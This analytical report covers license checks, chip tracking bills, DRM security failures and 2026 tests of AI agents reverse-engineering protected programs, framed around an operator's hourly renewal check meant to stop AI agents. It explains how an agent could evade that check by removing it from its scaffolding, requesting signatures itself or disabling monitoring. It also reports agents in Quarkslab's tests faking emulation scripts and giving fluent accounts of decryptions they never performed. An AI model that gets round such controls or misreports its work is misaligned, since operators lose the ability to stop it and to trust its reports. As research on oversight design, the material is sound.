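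How much protection is enough depends on how much the owner fears discovery. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale that runs from owners who make little effort and dread being discovered, through owners who will spend a lot but want to stay hidden, to owners who don't care who finds out. Surprise inspections and tamper-evident seals work on the first two types, but not on a government that has openly decided to break an agreement.

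American lawmakers have so far concentrated on finding out where chips are. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills under discussion in early December 2026. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. None was law yet. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group put the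 chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

The Chip Security Act would require much less than offline licensing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's campaign page for the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch. The Commerce Department would choose the method and, under the version that a House committee passed in March, would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would be enough under that version, but objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can hide things.

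The strictest method in the bill has the chip answer a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a signed answer comes back after a time t, the chip is at most

c × t / 2

away, where c is the speed of light. An answer within two milliseconds puts it within 300 kilometres. An owner can delay the answer and make the chip seem further away than it is, but can't make it seem nearer, unless he has extracted its key and given it to a computer in the right place. The attacks of 2025 therefore matter for location checks too.

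In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. The staff put nothing in writing. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where the chips are. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date, and that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,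 puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to tell most countries apart, except near a border.

Petrie had hoped that chipmakers would accept licensing in exchange for permission to sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. The three bills don't include that trade, because they ban the best chips and require tracking for the rest. If a smuggled chip stopped responding to tracking checks, that would alert the authorities, but the chip would keep working.

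### The owner of a chip and an agent running on it

Most of this work treats the chip's owner as the opponent. In the running example, the operator owns or rents the machine and wants the check to hold, and nobody with access to the building is trying to get past it. The $50 device and the disturbed power supply therefore matter much less, because an agent can send instructions to the hardware but can't attach anything to it.

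The separation isn't perfect. Some processors let software adjust their voltage and clock speed, so a designer who wants to rule out electrical faults has to lock those controls as well. The PlayStation 3's protection was broken by solving two equations, and an agent without access to a laboratory could still do that kind of calculation, or find a flaw in signed firmware by reading it.

Making a key unreadable also doesn't necessarily stop an agent from using it. Suppose the operator keeps the key that signs the hourly renewals in a secure chip on the agent's own machine. The agent can't copy the key, but with enough control of the machine, it can request a new signature every hour, because the chip can't distinguish the agent's requests from the operator's.

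Attestation is more useful here. If an agent removes the renewal check from its own scaffolding, the scaffolding will have a different fingerprint the next time it starts, and a tool gateway that requires an attestation can refuse it access. But the fingerprint normally covers only what the machine loaded at start-up, so it can miss a change to a program that is already running or to a settings file that nobody included. Attestation is harder still with a coding agent, because its job is to change files and the operator has to decide in advance which changes should count.

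An offline license would be a clumsy way to stop a single agent. It would halt all work on the chip, and with Petrie's example license that could take a week. It also restricts only the chip, so if someone has copied the model's weights, or the agent can reach another machine, the work can continue on hardware that has no license check. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are producing such chips in ever larger numbers.

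## The view that the check itself creates risk

The first three views concern whether a check can stop someone, and the fourth concerns its effects on everyone else. A license check is extra code that often runs with more privileges than the program it protects and may accept messages from a network. A flaw in the check therefore puts the customer's computer at risk. Removing the check also removes the flaw, so the risk falls mainly on customers who leave the check in place.

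How much harm such a flaw can do depends on the privileges of the program that contains it. An ordinary Windows program usually has only the permissions of the person who started it. A driver, or a service that runs under the system's own account, can change almost anything on the machine.

### Sony BMG's music discs

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG was selling music CDs that installed copy protection on Windows computers. On 31 October the programmer Mark Russinovich reported that a Sony BMG disc had put a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence, on one of his own machines. *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, by Halderman and Felten, analyzes the two systems the company had used. XCP was on 52 titles and more than 4.7 million discs, and MediaMax was on 37 of the company's titles and more than 20 million discs.

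XCP's makers hid their software to make it harder for customers to remove. A driver in the core of Windows concealed every file and program with a certain label in its name, whoever had written it. Malicious software normally needs administrator rights to hide itself this thoroughly, but on a machine with XCP it needed only the label. At least two malicious programs took advantage of this.

MediaMax installed files before it displayed a license agreement and left them there if the customer refused. One version also let any user of the computer alter its program files, so a user with limited rights could plant code that would run with another user's rights. Sony BMG's first patch for this flaw could trigger the attack it was meant to prevent. The uninstallers for both systems left behind a component through which a malicious website could run programs on the computer. Customers who removed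 the software on the company's advice were still exposed and had less reason to suspect it.

The protection achieved little in return. Halderman and Felten agreed with Schneier that no such system could keep songs off file-sharing networks. At best, the protection stopped some people from copying a disc for a friend. Anyone who had turned off Windows' autorun feature never received the software.

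Halderman and Felten attribute the recklessness to incentives. Small companies with little reputation to lose wrote both systems, and they could accept risks that a large record company would have refused if it had understood them. An operator that writes a check for its own agents has less of this problem, because it suffers if the check has a hole, but the problem returns if it buys the check from a supplier.

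### A game driver on office computers

SafeDisc was Macrovision's protection system for PC games. Microsoft included its driver in Windows XP, Windows Server 2003 and Windows Vista so that the games would run. A flaw in the driver that became public in 2007 let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer, though Vista was unaffected. In *Windows XP and 2003 local privilege escalation vulnerability*, Van Horenbeeck (2007) reported on 6 November that attack code had been circulating since mid-October and that attackers had used it in a limited number of incidents. Microsoft (2007) released a fix on 11 December, about eight weeks after the code appeared.

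An attacker could exploit the flaw only by having an account on the machine or persuading a user to run a program. But the driver came with Windows, so it was also on machines that had never been used for games. Microsoft said workstations and terminal servers, which many people log on to at once, were most at risk.

In September 2015 Microsoft switched the driver off on older versions of Windows as a precaution. Microsoft's *MS15-097* (2015) warns that this might stop some older games from running. Windows 10 had already dropped support for SafeDisc and for some versions of a similar system. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Windows Vista/7/8 Update Disables Safedisc DRM*, hundreds of old games would not run on Windows 10 unless their owners installed cracks or bought the games again, so paying customers were now looking for the same cracks that pirates used.

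### License managers in factories

Companies that use a lot of specialised software often run a license manager, a service that handles licenses for many products. When the security company Kaspersky tested the defences of industrial customers, it kept finding the same one, which was part of Gemalto's SafeNet Sentinel dongle system. *A silver bullet for the attacker*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes 14 flaws its researchers had found in the service by June 2017. The service ran with the highest privileges in Windows and accepted connections from the network. At least two of the flaws let a remote attacker run programs with those privileges, and most of the others could crash the service. ICS-CERT's *Gemalto Sentinel License Manager*, a US government advisory, rated the worst flaw 9.9 out of 10.

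Connecting the dongle once could install the service, even on a locked computer. Computer Weekly reported that the machine still accepted connections after the dongle was unplugged, so a company could still be exposed years after it stopped using the licensed program.

Gemalto had obfuscated the service, which protected its code from people who wanted to crack it but also made it harder for Kaspersky to examine. Yet the developers had left out defences against memory errors that most commercial software includes and that would have protected the customer.

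Nobody knows how many computers had the service. Securelist repeats an estimate that 40,000 organisations built it into their products, and estimates millions of users by assuming that each had 100 customers. A press release from Kaspersky (2018) gives a more cautious figure of possibly hundreds of thousands of systems or more. Kaspersky reported the first 11 flaws in early 2017, but Gemalto did not confirm a patch until late June, after repeated requests. When Kaspersky published its findings, it heard from several software makers that had not known of the problem and were still using flawed versions.

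In 2020 the security company Claroty disclosed six flaws in CodeMeter, a license manager from the German company Wibu-Systems. A mistake in how CodeMeter generated its encryption keys made it possible to find one in a few seconds instead of possibly days. Claroty's researchers could then send commands to any machine that ran CodeMeter. They could also forge licenses, and a malformed license could crash the industrial equipment that relied on CodeMeter.

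CISA's *Wibu-Systems CodeMeter (Update F)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, gives the most serious flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. It links to notices from 15 manufacturers whose products depended on CodeMeter, including Siemens, Rockwell, Schneider Electric and the medical equipment maker Dräger. Claroty warned that the manufacturers' customers might not know they had CodeMeter. CISA knew of no public attack tools for these flaws, and Wibu-Systems had released a fixed version before the flaws were disclosed.

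The Dutch government's cybersecurity centre announced fixes for another set of CodeMeter flaws on 28 August 2026 (NCSC, *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in CodeMeter Runtime van Wibu-Systems*, 2026). One flaw affected copies of CodeMeter that customers had set up as servers. According to Lutra Security's *Improper Access Control in Local-Only Configuration Commands* (2026), those copies carried out local-only configuration commands sent from any remote machine.

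Most of this evidence comes from weaknesses that researchers found, and few attacks are known. Kaspersky and Claroty both sell security products, so they have a reason to stress the danger. Nobody seems to have compared license software with other software that has the same privileges, and license software may be no worse. But people accept a web browser's flaws because they want a browser, while a license manager only gives them permission to use something they have already paid for.

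### Protections that players switched off

A check with modest privileges, such as Denuvo, can still do harm indirectly. To use the hypervisor bypasses of 2026, players had to turn off Windows security features. Tom's Hardware lists Virtualization-Based Security, which isolates Windows' security functions from the rest of the system, and Credential Guard, which protects login secrets. Players also had to let Windows load drivers without an approved signature. Early versions of the bypasses required turning off Secure Boot, which verifies the software that starts a PC, but TechSpot reported that the developers later removed that requirement.

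Irdeto warned that all this left computers open to ransomware and other malware. Irdeto has an interest in frightening pirates, but an administrator of the main piracy forum gave a similar warning. He wrote that a serious flaw in the hypervisor could give an attacker complete and undetectable access, even if the hypervisor's developers were honest. DenuvOwO has since disbanded, according to TweakTown, so some of its users may never get a fix if someone finds such a flaw.

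No major incident had resulted from it by the end of March, according to TorrentFreak. The people at risk had also chosen to take that risk, unlike Sony BMG's customers, and people who bought the game kept every protection. Blaming Denuvo for what pirates do to their own computers therefore goes too far. Still, a weakened computer may be shared by a family or connect to an office network, and people who bypass a check tend to use the easiest method.

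If the easiest way for an agent to keep running without a renewal is to disable the monitoring on its machine, a check that fails leaves the operator knowing less than having no check at all.

### The lapsed domain of November 2021

Checks also fail when nobody attacks them. On 7 November 2021, many games with Denuvo would not start because they could not reach the server that approved them. PC Gamer's *A great day for DRM* lists the then-recent releases *Guardians of the Galaxy* and *Football Manager 2022*, along with older titles such as *Shadow of the Tomb Raider*.

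The outage probably happened because Denuvo had not paid to renew the internet domain it used for activations. The registration had expired on 24 September, and PC Gamer suggested that the grace period for renewing it had run out that weekend, 44 days later. Denuvo never confirmed this, and KitGuru's *Expired domain to blame for Denuvo games being knocked offline* reports that the company acknowledged only an "unreachable domain". VGC's *DRM chaos left major PC games briefly unplayable this weekend* reports that Denuvo promised improvements, and quotes a player asking why a single-player game needed such a server at all. A cracked copy that no longer contacted Denuvo would have started as usual.

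Halderman and Felten had described this kind of failure years before, while discussing how a maker of copy protection might force customers to update. The software would regularly fetch a signed and dated list of permitted versions and block every protected disc if it could not get a recent one. An agent's hourly renewal is very similar. They pointed out that a computer without a network connection would eventually lock its owner out, that a bug could make the lockout permanent, and that the maker might go bankrupt and close the server. Letting the software continue without a list would avoid all three problems, but then anyone who wanted to escape the updates could block the connection.

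An operator faces the same choice, and an agent that must stop when no renewal arrives will also stop over an unpaid bill.

### The dispute over kill switches in chips

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) makes the fullest case against this kind of dependency. It argues that a built-in way to disable the company's chips remotely would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, and anyone who gained control of the switch could turn those off. Nvidia says good security uses several layers so that no single weakness can shut down the whole system.

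The post's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a backdoor. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and Nvidia adds that the government's access alone made people distrust the system. Nvidia also rejects the comparison with phones that can be erased remotely, because the phone's owner controls that feature and can choose not to use it.

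Nvidia had a commercial reason to say all this, since Chinese customers would be unlikely to want chips that Washington could turn off. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the post by David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, followed a summons from a Chinese regulator. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* links the interest in kill switches to American worries about supplying China with AI chips.

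Petrie's plan for offline licensing answers part of this, although it appeared the year before Nvidia's post. His chips would receive no remote commands, so a hacker would have no shutdown signal to send. Stealing the regulator's signing key would not let a hacker shut chips down either, because extra licenses only keep them running. An attacker would have to prevent the regulator from issuing licenses until the current ones ran out. Buyers would also know about the licensing, whereas much of Nvidia's post is about secret mechanisms. Petrie's plan covers only AI chips under export control, so it would not affect the game consoles and casino machines on Nvidia's list.

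Nvidia's own practice weakens its claim that such controls are always a bad idea. Its 2021 mining limiter was also a built-in restriction. And whoever holds the key that signs the H100's firmware could already write an update that disables the chip, though the owner would have to install it.

These answers don't resolve the objection about a single point of failure. Under offline licensing, every licensed chip depends on one regulator, or a small group of them, continuing to work. A legal dispute or a lost key could halt a hospital's research computers along with the cluster the regulator was worried about. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that an unlicensed chip might slow down instead of stopping. That would make such a failure less harmful, but it would also make the license less effective against someone breaking the rules.

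### When a check is a net loss

These cases differ in the privileges the check had, in who could send it commands, in what happened when it failed and in how much delay it bought. An operator can put the four together. Over a year, a check does more harm than good if

a × H + f × S > m × h × D.

The left side is the expected harm from the check itself. Here a is the chance that an attacker gets in through the check, and H is the harm they can then do, which depends mostly on the check's privileges. The number of accidental failures is f, and S is the harm from each. On the right, m is the chance that somebody tries to get past the check, h is the chance that it holds long enough for staff to act, and D is the damage they prevent by acting.

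Nobody can measure a or m precisely, but the formula is still useful at the extremes. If h is close to zero, the right side is too, so even a small risk makes the check do more harm than good. XCP's h was close to zero as a defence against file sharing, and its driver in the core of Windows added risk. Denuvo has done much better on both counts, with modest privileges and years of useful delay.

Whether the check is worthwhile also depends on whose benefits and harms are counted. A publisher that uses Denuvo gets the benefit, while its customers bear much of the harm when a server becomes unavailable. The check can therefore be worth having for the publisher and still do more harm than good overall.

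### The hourly renewal as a target

If the operator puts the renewal check on the agent's own machine, the obvious way to stop the agent from editing the check is to give it higher privileges than the agent has. But a flaw in the check could then give those privileges to the agent. One of the CodeMeter flaws of August 2026 was of this type. Lutra Security's *Local Privilege Escalation in CodeMeter Runtime on Windows* (2026) explains that CodeMeter runs with system privileges, so a local attacker might have used the flaw to gain greater rights. An agent with an ordinary account on the machine would be in the same position.

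A check with no more rights than the agent is easier to remove, but it gives an attacker very little and still stops a forgotten agent. By the formula, it may well be better than a check with extra privileges, because those privileges certainly raise H but raise h only if the code is good.

A check in the tool gateway needs no privileges on the agent's machine. But it sits next to the passwords for the database and the mail system, so the code that reads renewals should be as simple as possible. Two of the CodeMeter flaws of 2020 came from code that read incoming messages or license files without verifying their stated lengths. If the renewal channel also carries settings or software updates, a forged message can change settings or install software as well as keep an agent running.

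If a thief uses a stolen signing key to keep an agent running, the operator may be worse off than with no renewal system, because staff who believe the agent has stopped will not look for it. If one key signs for every agent, the thief can keep all of them running.

A thief needs the key, but someone who wants to stop the agents only has to break the renewal service. The nearest example is again a flaw in CodeMeter, described in Lutra Security's *Missing Sanity Checks for Buffer Lengths* (2026), through which a malformed request could crash a server over the network. If a renewal service had a similar flaw, an attacker could stop every agent within the hour without attacking any of them directly, and could demand money to leave the service alone. If some of the agents watch for intruders, the attack would also stop that monitoring.

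Renewing early makes short failures harmless. If the service issues a new hour-long renewal every ten minutes, each agent normally has at least 50 minutes left when the service fails. The operator can still stop an agent within an hour. If agents renew only when the hour is up, some of them stop almost as soon as the service fails.

Covering longer failures requires a second signer, which makes theft more likely. Suppose that each signer, independently of the others, is unavailable with probability q and has its key stolen with probability t. If either of two signers is enough, the chance that neither is available falls to q², but the chance that a thief gets a usable key rises to almost 2t. If both must sign, the risk of theft falls to t², but the chance that signing is impossible rises to almost 2q. Requiring any two of three signers reduces both risks, to about 3q² and 3t². If q and t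 are both 1%, each risk falls to about 0.03%.

That result depends on the signers being independent. Three signers that run the same software can all fail because of one flaw, as CodeMeter's 15 manufacturers discovered. Staff will also want a way to switch the check off when the service fails at a bad moment, and that override is as valuable to a thief as the renewal key.

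## Whether AI agents can do what human crackers did

For most of Denuvo's history, its protection held because only one or two people had the skill and patience to break it. The case for checks that only cause delay assumes that this skill stays rare. If AI agents now have it, a check in an agent's own code will delay the agent much less, and operators have more reason to keep a part the agent needs outside that code.

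The skill, called reverse engineering, is working out what a program does from the compiled instructions that a processor runs, without the source code that people wrote. Several groups tested agents on it in 2026, and some of the limits they found in spring were gone by autumn.

### Puzzles of a few dozen lines

Hobbyists practise on crackmes, small programs written as cracking exercises. David and Gervais (2026), in *CrackMeBench*, turned crackmes into a test for agents. They generated twelve new puzzles, each with 17 to 54 lines of source code, and added eight that hobbyists had already published. To solve a puzzle, an agent had to produce a password, a file or a key generator that the program would accept. The agent had five minutes, three submissions and the usual analysis tools, but no internet connection.

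| Model | New puzzles solved (of 12) | Cost per new puzzle solved | Public puzzles solved (of 8) | Cost per public puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | about $0.94 | 3 | about $4.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | about $0.93 | 2 | about $2.84 |
| Kimi K2 | 5 | about $0.34 | 1 | about $3.04 |

These costs include each model's failed attempts. Kimi K2 cost the least per new puzzle, although it solved the fewest, so someone with many easy targets might prefer it to a better model.

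The models did worse on the public puzzles, even though these had solutions on the web that the models might have seen in training. These programs were more complicated, and the time limit mattered more. Claude Opus 4.7 spent an average of 276 of its 300 seconds on each, and Kimi K2 spent 299. David and Gervais noticed that agents sometimes found the code that tested the password and then kept exploring until their time ran out. The low scores therefore partly measure speed. No model that missed a puzzle on its first submission solved it on its second or third.

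These puzzles are harder than cracking in one way, because the agent had to satisfy the check. For some puzzles, that meant working out the rule behind every valid key. A cracker can ignore the rule and change the branch that acts on the check's result. The puzzles are much easier in most other ways, because a few dozen lines leave very little room to hide anything. David and Gervais deliberately excluded commercial software and copy protection.

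### Agents and skilled people on the same two programs

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with people who had analysed the same two small programs in an earlier study. Each program had seven things to understand, worth a point each. The researchers used as their standard the ten people, out of 48 in that study, who had scored the most points for the time they spent on each program.

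An ordinary statistical test can fail to find a difference between two groups simply because it has too little data. Doria and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, and counted a model as not inferior only if they could rule out that it was more than one point worse than the top ten:

D = μ_agent − μ_human > −1,

where μ is the average score. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 met this condition on both programs. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 and 6.0 points, for example, against 6.7 and 5.5 for the top people. The three models took about 11 minutes per program. The people had taken 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other.

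The other six models did much worse, and two of them scored zero on one of the programs in every run. Two programs are a small sample, and both were public before the developers finished training some of the models. The people and the agents could only read the programs, while someone trying to remove a license check would normally run them too.

The agents scored similarly to people but read the code differently. On one program, about 86% of people's views were of code they had already seen, compared with 8% for the three best models. Those models fetched nearly the whole program, most of it only once, and reasoned about it from memory.

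This works only while the program fits into the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which here means fragments of words, not access tokens. Doria and colleagues converted 4,000 real programs back into something like source code and checked whether each result would fit in a window of a million tokens. Only 1.9% of Linux system programs were too large, but 39.1% of Windows applications were. Large modern games probably wouldn't fit either.

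Program size limits this method more than it limits agents in general. An agent can read part of a program, write down what it has learned and move on. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 introduction of that model, describes an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows. A license check is a small part of a large program, so an agent may not need to read the rest, unless the maker has scattered the check through the code, as Denuvo does.

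### What each layer of obfuscation cost

Most commercial programs worth cracking have some obfuscation. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* reports how obfuscation affected Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026. The researchers wrote a small program that accepted one eight-character password and used Tigress, an academic obfuscator, to produce 22 versions of it. Opus had to recover the password by reading the program, without running it. A second copy of Opus supervised and stopped any attempt that seemed stuck. Two attempts hung for technical reasons, and Opus solved eight of the other 20, or 40%.

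| Obfuscation | Versions attempted | Solved | Average cost of a success | Total spending per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | $0.43 | $0.43 |
| One layer | 6 | 4 | $2.35 | about $5.30 |
| Two layers | 6 | 3 | $2.13 | about $5.80 |
| Heavy stacks | 7 | 0 | none | about $30 spent without a success |

Elastic reports an average cost of $2.39 per success, but the eight costs it lists average $2.03. The last column of the table also includes the money spent on failures, which is closer to what an attacker would pay.

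The kind of layer mattered more than the number of layers. Disguising the program's arithmetic raised the cost by four cents. Control-flow flattening, which splits a program into pieces that a central dispatcher runs in the right order, raised it from $0.43 to $1.27. Translating the program for an invented processor, as Denuvo does, raised the cost to $6.00, about 14 times the original, and the time from two minutes to 25. Opus failed on all four versions that produced some of their code only while running, probably because it couldn't run them.

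A second layer of protection did not always raise the cost. The version that combined the invented processor with disguised arithmetic cost $3.85, less than the version with the invented processor alone. Elastic made only one attempt at each version, so some of these differences are due to chance. A repeat of the unprotected version, for instance, cost $0.36.

The failures on heavy stacks are less decisive than they look, because the supervisor stopped one of those attempts after about $2 and another after about $3, while the most expensive success cost $6. Elastic thought Opus might have managed even a doubled virtual machine with unlimited time and money and a little guidance.

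The researchers also took six of the versions that Opus had solved and applied the same kinds of obfuscation at their strongest settings. Opus solved all six again. The largest increase in cost was from $1.47 to $6.60, for flattening with disguised arithmetic, while the cost for the invented processor alone fell slightly.

Elastic then used Opus to write obfuscation against Opus, and in a week-long project produced three designs that defeated it. The first buried the puzzle under 100,000 layers of encryption. The program could open all of them in about 55 milliseconds, but an agent that couldn't run the program had to imitate the process slowly and used up its $10 budget. Elastic expected that advantage to disappear once agents could run what they were analysing. The second design showed the agent a harmless program and hid the puzzle behind it. One researcher was sure a skilled person with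 the same tools would see through this within five minutes. The third scattered the password test among 3,000 similar functions. Opus solved an early version in under 12 minutes for $2.56, then failed on a revised one after spending $8.83.

AI therefore makes protection easier to write as well as to attack. A company such as Denuvo can test each new version against agents before releasing it. An operator could do the same with a renewal check, but the result would apply only to the models used in the test.

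### Agents that went around the protection

Quarkslab, a security company that develops software protection, gave its agents more freedom. They could run code, emulate the target's processor and write their own tools, but had a limit of 80 minutes. Most sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, and later ones used Opus 5. The agents had to recover text hidden in a series of increasingly protected programs, which took about 45 minutes on average.

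Quarkslab never saw an agent undo a protection. The agents generally ran the part of the program that produced the hidden text and ignored the obfuscated code around it. Quarkslab concludes that obfuscation still works, since it forces an attacker to abandon the easiest method. That may reassure someone who wants to keep the code's design secret, but it doesn't do much for someone who only wants to stop a check from being bypassed. Human crackers also often went around protections instead of undoing them, and the hypervisor bypasses of 2026 left Denuvo's checks in place.

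The agents' reports were unreliable. Some described honest work, but others came with a script that was supposed to emulate the program and instead printed the answer, which the agent had found another way. In one session, the testers had accidentally left the list of answers where the agent could find it, and the agent returned the correct text with a fluent account of a decryption it had never carried out. The agent's reports sounded equally confident whether the conclusion was right or invented.

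This makes it harder to use agents to estimate how long a check will last. An operator might ask an agent to get past a copy of the operator's own renewal check. If the agent reports success, someone has to confirm that the altered program runs without a renewal. A report of failure is harder to verify, because the agent may have stopped early or followed a false trail.

The agents often followed false leads. One saw "sh2" in a file name, took it for a processor from the 1990s, and looked for tools to read that processor's instructions. Quarkslab had meant "string hider, version 2". Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues tested three agents on 24 reverse-engineering tasks and found similar weaknesses. Those agents trusted what they observed too readily, kept to plans that weren't working, relied on patterns from their training and ran short of context.

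Quarkslab would use these habits against them. It recommends that a program that detects tampering never crash, but return a believable wrong answer instead. The delayed failures in *Dungeon Master* worked similarly. Quarkslab also advises against testing the environment and then visibly branching on the result. The program can instead mix the result into the key that decrypts its data, so that in the wrong environment the data decrypts to garbage and there is no branch to change. Everything is still on the attacker's machine, though, and Quarkslab accepts that a program containing all it needs to reveal a secret can only make the attack take more effort.

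Radey, West and Fawaz (2026), in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, expected software makers to exploit agents' slowness as well. An agent takes time to think between steps, so a program could refuse to continue if paused for too long, though faster models would weaken that defence.

One of Quarkslab's follow-up experiments supports keeping a needed part on a server. The agent had to make a phone app's request to a server succeed, and its attempts failed because it lacked information stored only on the server. It succeeded by reading that information from the server, which the testers were running on the same computer.

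### Thales' test of its own protection

Thales, which makes dongles and other license protection, published a test in June 2026 that strongly favours its own product. *The Mythos Era* (Bear, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 used 970 times as many tokens on a protected program as on the unprotected one and then recommended giving up.

Thales had planted ten security flaws in the program, which was small at 161 kilobytes. When the program was unprotected, Opus found eight of them in 3 minutes and 10 seconds, using 342,000 tokens. Thales then applied Sentinel LDK Envelope Plus, a product that encrypts and obfuscates a finished program and resists attempts to alter or trace it. Opus found no flaws in the protected version in 6 hours and 43 minutes, using 332 million tokens. The testers gave it every extra tool it requested, and it wrote some of its own. Bear argues that protection of this quality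 allows time to find and fix flaws, but does not claim that it makes analysis impossible.

This is the clearest of these tests of a commercial licensing product, and the agent was not short of time or tools. But Bear works for the seller and describes only one run with protection and one without. The test also measured whether the agent could find a flaw, which requires understanding in detail what the code does, whereas removing a license check may require understanding only the check. But Envelope Plus also resists changes to the program, which would obstruct a cracker more than an agent that only reads the code to find flaws. The result shows that good commercial protection could stop Opus 4.7 from understanding a small program, but not how long a license check in that program would have lasted.

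### Larger budgets and better models

Elastic and Thales both describe agents that failed after spending a lot. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether spending more would be enough, using nine models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles from hacking competitions. Agents that had failed when their money ran out were given larger budgets. Claude Opus 4.7 then solved 14% of the puzzles it had failed this way (about four of 28), and GPT-5 solved 10% (about three of 29).

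Across all the models, agents found 85% of their solutions within five minutes. Failed attempts lasted six to eight times as long as successful ones. On hard puzzles, the agents typically recovered the program's structure but didn't understand what the important part did. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that these agents were limited more by competence than by resources.

This is partly reassuring for an operator, because an agent of that kind can't get past a hard check just by trying for longer. But the limit is one of competence, so a better model could remove it as soon as it is released. The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

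They also found that models could solve some of the easier puzzles from the descriptions, without examining the program. The models' developers had presumably trained them on published solutions. A fair test of newer models therefore needs programs that no model has seen.

### GPT-6 Astra on protected programs

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, SRE-Bench. Specialists spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, including games, file compressors and firmware for small devices. The programs average 16,900 lines, about 470 times the average for CrackMeBench's new puzzles. The team also wrote 44 protections, many of them based on techniques that commercial obfuscators use, and combined them with the programs to make 262 versions with six tasks each. Some of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google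 DeepMind, which make some of the models tested.

In the standard setting, which limited spending, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the versions and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. Results varied widely by kind of program. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 66% of the network programs and none of the games, although it averaged 3.5 of the six points there.

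The AI companies also ran some models internally, with no spending limit and without the safeguards that normally block risky requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in a single attempt in its internal run. The difference from 31.5% probably comes from the larger budget and the missing safeguards, so a larger budget may have helped this model a lot, unlike the older models that Benkraouda and colleagues studied. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

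If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in four would be

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴.

If attempts were independent, a 55.9% success rate per attempt would give about a 96% chance of at least one success in four attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 68.7%, so its failures were clustered on particular programs and trying again often didn't help. GPT-6 Astra's failures showed almost no such clustering.

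The four-attempt figure counts a version as solved if any of the attempts was right. Spence and colleagues point out that an agent still has trouble telling which attempt was right. This is easy to tell with an ordinary license check, because the cracked program either runs or doesn't, but delayed failures and believable wrong answers make it harder.

The effect of protection also depended on the model. On otherwise identical programs, the 44 protections reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 points out of six to 2.50 and left weaker models close to zero. For those weaker models, each point cost up to 35.3 times as much on protected programs. The protections stopped most models in the test, but GPT-6 Astra, the best one, largely kept its score at 1.5 times the cost per point.

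The agents coped well with compiler optimization, which rearranges code to make it faster and frustrates human analysts. Removing the names that programmers had given to functions and variables hurt the agents more. Spence and colleagues infer that agents rely on names as clues where a person might trace the program's instructions.

### Commercial games and refusals

SRE-Bench comes closer to real protected software than the earlier tests, but its tasks involve understanding a program, and none requires removing a license check. None of these tests set an agent against Denuvo, so they don't show how many days GPT-6 Astra would need to crack a new game. A big game has far more than 16,900 lines, and Denuvo's makers have spent over a decade adapting to attackers. Still, the 2026 results make it hard to argue that cracking needs a rare kind of person.

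Hobbyists have already used AI to decompile commercial games, or convert them back into readable code that others can alter or move to a PC. Landymore (2026), in *Grand Theft Auto VI’s Publisher Deeply Concerned About Efforts Reverse Engineer Game*, describes people who did this to old or console-only games with models such as Claude. The work used to take years by hand. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* reports that people have also used AI to reverse-engineer old versions of Photoshop and bank mainframe software. Some of these programs were probably easier targets because of their age. Decompiling a game isn't the same as cracking its license, but it requires much of the same skill.

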